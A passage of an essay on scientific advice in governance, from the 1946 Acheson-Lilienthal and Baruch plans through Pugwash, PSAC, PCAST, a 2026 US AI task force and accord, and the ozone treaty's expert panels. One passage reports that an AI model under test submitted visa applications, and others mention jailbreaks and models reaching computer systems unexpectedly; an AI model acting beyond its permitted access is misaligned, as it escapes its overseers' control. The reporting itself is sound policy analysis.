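Nuclear power was harder to classify as safe or dangerous. The consultants proposed to let countries run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, meaning plutonium or uranium-235 treated so that it would still generate power but would not readily explode. They estimated that a government that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. But the fuel would have to come from dangerous reactors, which would also generate power, so about half of all atomic power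 would have to stay under international control.

Doubts about denaturing soon arose. The report came out on 28 March, and by 9 April Groves had called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered, according to the State Department press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The consultants had themselves warned that a determined state could remove the denaturant, and that new methods might make even the treated material explosive. They expected the boundary between safe and dangerous to change, and wanted somebody competent to keep revising it.

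An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would do that job and all the other dangerous ones. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the safe work under licence.

International ownership was the central idea because it changed what an inspector had to prove. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector learns very little from finding a mine, but if only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation from the day it opens, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also know the technology at first hand, and its engineers could monitor national reactors while visiting to give advice. The consultants thought such work would attract much better people than policing would.

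A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants did not think guards could prevent this, and they expected any United Nations force to be little more than a token. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those within its borders, the others could take over those within theirs. A seizure would be an unmistakable sign of warlike intent, and other governments would have some time to respond before the first bomb was ready.

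The consultants did not say what the response should be. *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history, says that they were intentionally silent on enforcement and that they also avoided the question of the veto in the UN Security Council.

The consultants said almost as little about the transition. The United States would have to hand over its knowledge, its plants and eventually its bombs in stages, but they left the order and timing largely to negotiators. They thought the schedule could decide whether other governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. This was a sensible way for five people to limit a seven-week study, but it meant that nobody had tested the plan against the likely objections of the Soviet Union, whose agreement was needed most. They also assured American readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed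 halfway, which was unlikely to appeal to the Soviet government.

### Baruch's version

In March President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new commission. Oppenheimer went through the report at Baruch's home on 5 April, and one of Baruch's colleagues took notes. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Hancock, 1946) records that Oppenheimer thought the proposed system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". He recommended making an honourable offer anyway, to find out whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate.

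Hancock was more troubled by another of Oppenheimer's views, that the American people would act quickly if a country broke the agreement. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, yet the other powers had not prepared. He called this the crux of the issue. The consultants had designed a system to warn of violations, and Hancock was asking who would respond to a warning.

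Baruch consulted military men as well as scientists. In May he asked seven generals and admirals, including Leahy (1946), in writing for their views on atomic control and on how to outlaw war.

Baruch presented the American proposal on 14 June. In the speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept most of the consultants' structure, including international management of dangerous activities and the distribution of plants among countries. He added penalties, fixed in advance, for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or wilfully interfering with its work. No great power could use its veto to protect a violator. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for long debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once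 the controls and penalties were in force.

Baruch used the penalties and the limit on the veto to address enforcement, which the consultants had left alone. This was a serious but partial attempt to answer Hancock's question. Without a veto, the other countries could vote to punish the Soviet Union or the United States, but they would still have had to be willing to fight that country.

Baruch had Truman's support. A transcript from the Truman Library (1946) shows that the president endorsed everything in the proposal when reporters asked him about its veto provisions on 20 June.

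Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had replied the day before with a proposal that reversed the American order. Smith (1946) reported in a US embassy telegram that Gromyko wanted a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The Soviets insisted on keeping their veto. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they also wanted weapons abolished before any international authority was created, and argued that talks could not be fair while only the Americans had the bomb.

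The UN Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (*First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council*, 30 December 1946). Truman congratulated Baruch on the proposal's acceptance in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch* (1947). But an agreement to control atomic weapons would have been worth little without the Soviet Union.

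Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), follows the talks to their end. The Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947 and took no decisive action on the second report that September. In a third report, in May 1948, the negotiators admitted they had reached a stalemate. The talks ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb.

### Explaining the failure

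The Soviet Union had objections to the plan beyond Baruch's demand about the veto over punishments. A press account of the vote, in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, described the veto as the only major point of disagreement. If that was right, a more tactful American delegate might have saved the plan by dropping the demand. But Gromyko had also rejected the order in which the two sides were to give things up, and Oppenheimer had called the plan incompatible with the Soviet system ten weeks before Baruch's speech. Even in the consultants' version, an international agency would have run mines and plants on Soviet territory, and its geologists would have had the right to return for new surveys.

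A second explanation is that the Soviet government intended to build a bomb whatever it was offered. Wu writes that the government tried to reduce the bomb's influence on diplomacy while "striving vigorously to secure its own nuclear capability". The bomb programme does not quite prove this explanation, because a state whose rival had a monopoly would want a bomb as insurance, even if it would have given up the programme on good terms.

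The third explanation is that the American monopoly made it almost impossible to find terms both countries would accept. The consultants thought the Authority must first control raw materials, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium deposits early, while the United States kept its bombs until later. The Soviets wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, which would have required the Americans to disarm on trust.

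American politics made this harder. In July 1946, during the talks, Congress passed a law that barred the government from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. Wu thinks this may have led other countries to doubt that the Americans were sincere. The army had also discharged nearly seven million people by April, and with fewer soldiers the United States had more reason to keep its bombs.

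The first explanation seems the weakest. The other two are hard to separate, since either would have produced a Soviet refusal. Wu also criticises the American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviets required. That criticism applies to the consultants too, although they had said that winning other countries' agreement was outside their study. Their experience shows that a rival can reject even a carefully designed scheme that needs its consent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, found that researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a cautionary tale, though some have revived the consultants' idea of international control. But the plan failed while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, so that one failure does not show whether such a scheme would fail between more equal powers.

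### Pugwash

The consultants wrote their plan before any Soviet scientist could comment on it. Scientists from both blocs began meeting regularly only a decade later. A founder of the meetings recalls in Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* that Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any contact under Stalin, and that preparations for a joint conference started soon after his death in 1953. But he credits the philosopher Bertrand Russell with starting the movement. In 1955 Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto that called on scientists to meet and assess the dangers of the new weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference, which took place in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia.

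Pugwash participants met in private and spoke for themselves, so they could explore an idea without committing their governments to it. The conferences became the model for what diplomats later called track-two dialogue, in which experts from rival states talk unofficially and report back to their governments. American and Chinese AI scientists now hold such talks.

Participants could learn why the other side objected to a proposal before any minister had defended it in public. But the conferences had no official standing, and their influence depended on whom the scientists could reach at home. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* describes the meetings as a useful back channel throughout the Cold War, but says Western scientists had limited political power compared with grass-roots movements.

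People credit Pugwash mainly for its role in two treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. The case for limiting defences is less obvious than the case for limiting bombs. If one side can shoot down most of the missiles the other has left after a first strike, the other may fear such a strike and build many more missiles so that some get through. This sort of argument can persuade scientists on both sides, because a physicist in Moscow can check it without trusting the American who makes it.

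The strongest claims come from Underwood (2009), an admirer whose biography *Joseph Rotblat* credits the conferences, and Rotblat in particular, with both treaties and the ban on biological weapons. Rotblat, a physicist, helped found Pugwash and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it. A literature review commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was more measured. It found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in making both treaties possible, according to *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an online encyclopedia entry. The entry also repeats a report that Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his own views against nuclear weapons.

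Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, notes that Pugwash is hard to study because its meetings were private and its organisation was complicated. Privacy helped the scientists speak freely, but it has left historians relying heavily on participants' memories. The leaders also helped shape the record through their official history, which reduced Eaton, whose politics embarrassed them, to a man who supplied money and logistics.

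Both treaties had other possible causes. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, the American physicist von Hippel (2025) thinks politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and his first example is the test ban. Public alarm about tests like the 1954 American explosion at Bikini Atoll, which had the force of 15 million tons of TNT, might have pushed governments towards a ban anyway. Meanwhile, JASON's members and others were working on how to detect secret tests. Soviet leaders could have accepted limits on missile defences as part of a bargain with the Americans, even if no scientist had convinced them that defences were dangerous. Pugwash probably helped with both treaties, but the evidence does not show that either would have failed without it.

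Some critics object to Pugwash's goals. According to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the editor of a journal issue on the conferences called the goal of a world without nuclear weapons "deeply misguided". This objection is independent of the claim that the scientists had no influence.

The consultants asked governments for far more than the later treaties did, and they asked when only one side had the bomb. By 1963 both sides had it, and neither treaty required a government to give up its arsenal or let an international agency run its mines. The two cases therefore don't show that informal talks work better than a finished plan.

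## Councils that advise the US president: PSAC and PCAST

From late 1957, a small group of American scientists reported directly to the president, whereas scientists returning from a Pugwash conference had to find someone in government who would listen. Harry Truman had created a science advisory committee in 1951 but placed it inside the Office of Defense Mobilization. Dwight Eisenhower moved it into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) about six weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. PSAC had 16 members, according to Palladium.

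Most members kept their university posts and came to Washington for a couple of days a month. Their chairman, James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also became Eisenhower's full-time science adviser. Killian could therefore learn what Eisenhower was about to decide and bring him the committee's view in time.

### Two decisions in 1958

Early in 1958 Eisenhower leaned towards leaving space to the Pentagon, where the armed services were already competing for it. Killian and the committee wanted a civilian agency built around an existing system of aeronautics laboratories. Eisenhower approved their plan in March, and Congress created NASA that July.

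The second decision concerned nuclear tests. Eisenhower had heard about them mainly from the head of the Atomic Energy Commission and from weapons scientists such as Edward Teller, who opposed any halt. In April 1958 PSAC told him that a halt would benefit the United States. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had judged that a network of monitoring stations could detect all but the smallest explosions. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and agreed on a design for such a network, and in August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year.

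The technical advice was too optimistic. American underground tests that autumn showed that small buried explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had assumed, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. Even so, PSAC had given the president a second technical opinion on a subject where one agency had supplied nearly all the expertise. Lewis Branscomb had good grounds for ranking PSAC far above JASON in influence.

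### The supersonic airliner

By 1969 the government was paying most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner at Boeing. Richard Nixon's science adviser asked a panel to review the project. The panel's chairman was Richard Garwin, a JASON physicist who also sat on PSAC. The panel recommended that the government stop paying for the prototypes. Nixon went ahead with the project, and the White House kept the report confidential.

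Garwin then testified to Congress against the airliner in 1970, relying on published information. He said one of these aircraft would make as much noise on take-off as 50 jumbo jets. Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The administration released the panel's report that August, after citizens sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act.

Garwin's defenders could say that he worked for the government part-time, disclosed no secrets and spoke as a citizen on a matter that Congress had to vote on. The White House also had reason to complain, because a president will not think aloud in front of advisers who may campaign against his decisions, and he may stop asking for their advice. But in this case confidentiality also kept an expert finding from Congress, which was paying for the project.

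Other PSAC members had publicly opposed Nixon's missile defence system. After his re-election in November 1972, Nixon accepted the members' resignations and appointed no replacements. In January 1973 he sent Congress a plan to abolish the White House science office as well, and it took effect that summer. He said he wanted a smaller White House staff. The public quarrels very likely contributed, though it is hard to say how much. JASON survived the loss of its main sponsor because other agencies still wanted its reports, but PSAC served only the president, so nobody else could keep it going.

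Congress restored a White House science office in 1976, and George H. W. Bush created the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in 1990.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Nixon signed the Federal Advisory Committee Act on 6 October 1972, a few weeks before he dismissed PSAC. Members of Congress had found that nobody knew how many advisory committees the government had, and they suspected that industries were using some of them to influence officials in private.

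The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that include people from outside the federal government and that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. Before such a group meets, officials must file a charter that states its purpose, who it reports to and what it will cost. The charter normally lapses after two years unless they renew it. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and officials must make sure that neither the appointing authority nor any special interest improperly influences the advice. They must announce meetings in advance and let the public attend and submit statements. A federal employee must approve each agenda and attend the whole meeting. The public can see minutes, drafts and working papers, except for material protected under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials can close a meeting to discuss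 state or business secrets.

The requirement of balance is the weakest of these. The Act contains no test for it, and judges have disagreed about whether a court can enforce it. A balanced committee can also include members with a financial stake in its advice. A separate criminal law bars federal employees, including most temporary expert advisers, from working on particular matters that affect their own finances, but advice on broad policy usually falls outside this rule, and the appointing official can waive it for an adviser whose expertise the government needs.

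There are several lawful ways around the Act. Groups made up entirely of federal officials are exempt, as are committees of the CIA and the Federal Reserve. The National Academies follow their own, lighter rules. An agency can buy advice from a contractor, as JASON's sponsors do through MITRE. A small subcommittee can do the work in private and pass its draft to the full committee for approval in public. In 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders can take part in an official group's meetings without bringing it under the Act, provided they have no vote or veto. The government also argued that the Act did not cover the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to study AI and defence, but a judge ruled in 2020 that it did.

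### PCAST's first thirteen members

The White House named the first members of Donald Trump's new PCAST in March 2026. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) summarised a press release that said every president since Franklin Roosevelt had established such a committee. This claim leaves out the years after Nixon closed PSAC.

The council can have up to 24 members. Seven of the first thirteen ran technology companies: Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Jacob DeWitte of the nuclear company Oklo and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Five others had made their careers in business or investment, among them Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The physicist John Martinis was the only academic researcher. David Sacks,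 a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official, were to co-chair the council.

There is a serious argument for a membership like this, because companies hold much of the evidence about advanced AI, and people who build chips and data centres know what is feasible and what it costs. An academic panel can miss a great deal, as JASON's did in 2017 when it took most of its briefings from professors. Executives also do not always protect their industry. In 1946 the five consultants, three of them company executives, proposed taking the dangerous atomic plants out of private hands.

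The financial interest is much more direct in PCAST's case. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that developers use to train models, and Oracle and Dell also sell computing. A recommendation to slow training or delay releases could cost all four companies sales, and Meta and Google develop models themselves. Some of these companies' rivals are not represented on the council. Goldman noted that the list of members omitted Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and anyone from Microsoft. It also included nobody from Anthropic. A council with members from only some developers might judge the others more harshly, or write standards that its own members' companies already meet.

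Executives' knowledge justifies asking them for evidence, but it is a much weaker reason to let them write the conclusions. A council could question them as witnesses and leave the drafting to people with less at stake. A wider membership would also have helped officials show that the council met the Act's requirement of balance.

### "Super intelligence" and the accord

PCAST gained a more pressing task in the autumn of 2026. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September the White House issued an executive order and announced an agreement with AI companies, both using the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers this term for artificial intelligence in general. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people in almost every field. An American official who now refers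 to "SI companies" therefore means AI companies, and is not claiming that such a system exists.

Agencies changed their wording quickly. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, revised a web page the day after the order that it had created nine years earlier, in 2017. The page, *Super intelligence*, describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts", but the text with its main image still refers to "different areas of AI".

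Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. Duball described it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Company leaders also promised to meet regularly to agree on good practice. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Three of the six signatories have a chief executive or a co-founder on PCAST.

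### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside.

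The Force is therefore a committee of officials who can act on their decisions, and PCAST is the expert body that advises them. If Sacks and Rice have no vote, the Force probably falls outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, in which case the public has no right to attend its meetings or read its papers. PCAST consists mostly of private citizens and is not exempt from the Act.

The Force acted before it had formally met. According to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that this incident prompted the Force's first "action". Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

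*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the members adopted the charter at their first official meeting on 15 October. This gave the Force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should be responsible for. The administration may extend the period or hand the work to an agency. The charter also calls for a review of how companies report hacks and other incidents, and for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main manager of the risks.

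*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord. Michael would build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). According to NDTV, the Force also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, and the White House said that members had not discussed any new laws or rules.

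The Force also commissioned a report from PCAST on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". The third area covers incidents like the one that had just occurred with the visa applications. The subjects are sensible, and a report that arrives before February could be highly relevant in Cash and colleagues' sense, because officials with real power would then be deciding these questions.

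Its credibility will be harder to establish. Zuckerberg and Huang run companies that signed the accord, so a frank chapter on accountability would have to assess whether their own promises are adequate. Sacks co-chairs the council that writes the report and also takes part in the group that ordered it. PSAC's sponsor wanted a second opinion on what his agencies told him, whereas the government has now asked for an opinion on an industry from a council drawn largely from that industry.

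Before the work began, Clayton had also told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," arguing that a lead over foreign adversaries would make the other risks easier to handle. Kupor added that if America slowed down, its adversaries would carry on. They may be right, but a government would want independent advice on whether a country can race safely and whether rivals would agree to slow down together. None of PCAST's three areas clearly includes either question.

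The PCAST report had apparently not appeared by early December. Meanwhile, the administration has mostly set up arrangements for enforcement and company promises. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate prosecutions and serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It will also advise on proposals that promote the technology "without burdensome regulation".

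On 3 December members of the Force met the accord's six signatories, who agreed to several deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

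These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, since an outsider can at least ask whether a company has hired an auditor. They don't settle the harder questions of what the auditor may see and who learns the result. Kupor suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he said the government would not simply take the companies' word for it. But the administration may leave much of the detail to the companies. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, wrote that Clayton might let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organisation to set safety and security standards.

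### The government's own testers

Officials who want to verify a company's claims need people who can test its models. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small part of the Commerce Department, exists to do this. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An advisory council without such test results has to rely largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

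CAISSI is poorly placed to supply them. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Agencies were spending nearly as much on JASON's reports in 2019, and JASON's members needed little equipment for their work. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

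Testing AI agents is getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can get the outcome right and still make a serious mistake along the way, which testers will find only by examining every step. There is still no standard process for this.

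In November the Associated Press wrote that officials had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Supporters of the arrangement think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. PSAC's history gives them some support, because the committee had existed for six years when Eisenhower moved it into the White House, and it gained much of its influence from the move. A test result is also more useful if it reaches Clayton's group before a model's release than a careful paper is if nobody in power reads it.

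Critics fear that the White House could change or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objected more broadly to treating model safety as a national security matter that officials settle in secret. He thought this pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and he wanted the government to explain such decisions in public.

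The halt in publications had begun by August, so the reported line to the White House probably did not cause it. But the halt and the line together are worse than either alone. If CAISSI still published its results, outsiders could compare them with what officials said, and a close relationship with the White House would do less harm. While it publishes nothing, a president's staff could ignore or soften an unwelcome result without anyone outside knowing, much as Nixon's White House kept Garwin's report from Congress. Because the line is informal, no charter states who may see a draft or ask for changes.

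CAISSI's purpose would remain unsettled even if it had more access to the White House. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outside evaluators. One answer is that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, whereas a government tester with its own budget would not depend on company fees. Without a legal right to inspect the models, though, it would still need the companies' permission.

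## The ozone treaty's expert panels

Richard Nixon could close PSAC because no law required a president to have a science advisory committee. By contrast, Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, requires them to review the treaty's limits on ozone-destroying chemicals at least every four years and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review.

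The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, foams and solvents. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancers and cataracts. Scientists had warned of this since the early 1970s, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), a record of treaty talks. In 1985 a British team reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

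Governments signed the treaty in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. Most atmospheric scientists already expected CFCs to thin the ozone layer eventually, but the strongest evidence that CFCs had caused the hole came just after the signing. The treaty therefore makes it hard to generalize Pouget and colleagues' claim about shared scientific understanding. Some shared understanding was enough for a modest first step, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s.

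### From finding to limit

The treaty has three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies the harm to people and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies what could replace the chemicals and at what cost. In the first round of reports, in 1989, scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole, and technical experts judged that industry could replace nearly all of them by 2000. The next year, in London, governments agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000. In 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996.

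Governments could act this fast partly because they can tighten the schedule for a listed substance by an adjustment, which enters into force automatically. To add a new substance, they need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The most recent amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier refrigerants. HFCs do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. By July 2026, 173 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

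Governments also choose most of TEAP's questions. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the scientific and technology panels for more information on nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty. Lesotho withdrew the proposal immediately after presenting it, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that a heated debate followed. Some delegates thought the gas lay outside the treaty's scope.

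### Engineers from the regulated industries

TEAP has about 20 members. Its technical options committees, which have about 20 members each, do most of the detailed work on refrigeration, foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, and medical and chemical uses. Many of the experts have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals.

Engineers on the panels know things that an atmospheric chemist doesn't. In the 1980s electronics makers washed circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, partly because American military specifications required it. Engineers from the companies and the armed forces tested whether a board washed in water would still work years later inside a missile. The Pentagon then relaxed its specifications, and several large companies gave up the solvent ahead of the treaty's deadline. Having competitors on the same committee also helps, because when one engineer calls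 a substitute impossible, another may already be using it.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8* sets out the rules that governments adopted for TEAP in 2012. A government must nominate each TEAP member, and the parties' annual meeting appoints them for up to four years at a time. The co-chairs of each technical committee appoint its other members in consultation with TEAP. Every nomination requires full consultation with the expert's government, and about half the experts should come from developing countries. Members may not currently represent a government, and they take no instructions from governments or employers. They work by consensus but must report minority views. TEAP can comment on a committee's report but not rewrite it.

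Each year members must disclose any jobs, shares, patents and paid research that bear on the work, as well as the financial interests of a partner or dependant. They must report any material change within 30 days. A salary from a chemical company does not automatically disqualify anyone. A conflict exists if a reasonable person would think that an interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity, or appears to, or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions do not count as a conflict. Members may keep an interest confidential for commercial reasons, but must then stay out of every discussion of related topics.

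If consultation fails to resolve a dispute, TEAP can exclude a member from a defined area of work by a three-quarters vote of the other members. That threshold is hard to reach in a group of about 20 people who may have worked together for years. Excluded members can still answer the others' questions, so the panel can use their expertise without letting them write the conclusion.

TEAP is not allowed to recommend policy. When delegates asked in July 2026 about PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals that some governments want to restrict, a TEAP speaker named Woodcock replied that the panel's advice was always policy-neutral. But he added, according to a draft record by the Ozone Secretariat, that regulatory decisions, and delays in making them, could affect which alternatives were available. A delegate could easily hear this statement of fact as a complaint.

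### A request to keep using methyl bromide

The panels find it hardest to keep to technical advice when a country asks to go on using a substance after it is banned. Farmers inject methyl bromide gas into soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds before planting strawberries or tomatoes. In 1997 governments agreed that developed countries would phase it out by 2005, except for quarantine treatments and any uses that the parties accepted as critical. A use could qualify as critical only if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The country also had to show that its growers were keeping their use to a minimum, could not rely on existing stocks, and were working on alternatives.

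The largest request came from the United States. American growers applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose staff reviewed the applications and combined them into a national request. In early 2003 the government asked for about 9,900 tonnes for 2005. This was 39 percent of the roughly 25,500 tonnes the country had consumed in 1991, the baseline year.

TEAP's methyl bromide committee assessed the request crop by crop. Its members asked for missing data, compared the growers' claims with field trials of other treatments, and looked for ways to use less gas, such as covering the soil with less permeable plastic film. TEAP reported the results to the governments, which made the decision.

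Governments failed to agree on the American request at their annual meeting in Nairobi in November 2003. The treaty had already limited developed countries to 30 percent of their baseline for 2003 and 2004, so the request would have given American growers more methyl bromide after the ban than before it. Governments called an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004 and approved 8,942 tonnes, or 35 percent of the American baseline. No more than 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, which kept new supply at the old 30 percent limit. The other 1,283 tonnes had to come from stocks. That November, governments added about 610 tonnes to the total.

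The committee could estimate how much gas a tomato farm needed, but field trials could not show that new supply should be capped at exactly 30 percent. Governments chose that figure because it allowed the United States most of what it wanted without an open increase in production.

### Suspicion of the experts

Chemical companies that made CFCs could hope to sell the replacements. Strawberry growers had no similar gain to hope for and would lose money if yields fell without methyl bromide, while competitors in developing countries such as Mexico could use it until 2015. The companies that made methyl bromide stood to lose sales, often to rivals.

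The committee therefore needed advice on soils and pests from people who often had ties to growers or fumigant makers. Environmentalists suspected these experts of exaggerating how hard it was to switch to alternatives. Growers thought the committee relied too heavily on small trials that were a poor guide to losses on real farms. Better data could not fully settle the argument, because whether an alternative is "economically feasible" depends on how much profit a grower should have to give up, and governments had set no figure.

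Governments ordered a review of the committee's procedures at the March 2004 meeting and adopted new ones that November, including rules on members' interests. Disclosing those interests helps readers weigh an expert's advice, but it doesn't make it easier to find an expert on strawberry diseases who has never worked with the strawberry industry.

The stocks caused another quarrel because the EPA treated companies' figures on them as confidential. Later disclosures showed that the stocks had exceeded a full year's exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over the American rules on exemptions. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that American judges could not enforce decisions that the treaty's parties had made after the country ratified it. The limits on the exemption were therefore a political commitment in the United States.

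By 2016 the American exemption had shrunk to about 235 tonnes, less than 1 percent of the baseline. At their meeting in November 2026, governments reduced the committee's routine reporting to once every two years.

### TEAP's estimate for the fund

TEAP also estimates how much money developing countries need to comply. Since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has paid the extra costs that the treaty imposes on them, and governments replenish it every three years. In July 2026 TEAP estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion.

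Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted the estimate based on countries' actual consumption rather than the maximum the treaty allowed. The American delegate called the scenarios "maximalist". China and Indonesia, which can receive money from the fund, wanted it to match the needs TEAP had identified. TEAP conceded that it had been optimistic to assume that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would ratify it.

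allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) gives TEAP's revised range as $1.23 billion to $1.692 billion. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) credits the same range to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, which recommended a sum close to the previous period's record $965 million.

According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The total was little more than half of TEAP's lowest figure. Donors had a reasonable argument, since a large unspent balance suggests that an earlier estimate was too high. But TEAP had already revised its figures in response to their questions, and the remaining gap looks too large to be a technical disagreement. The estimate gave both sides a common calculation to argue over, and the donors then decided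 how much to pay.

### The state of the ozone layer

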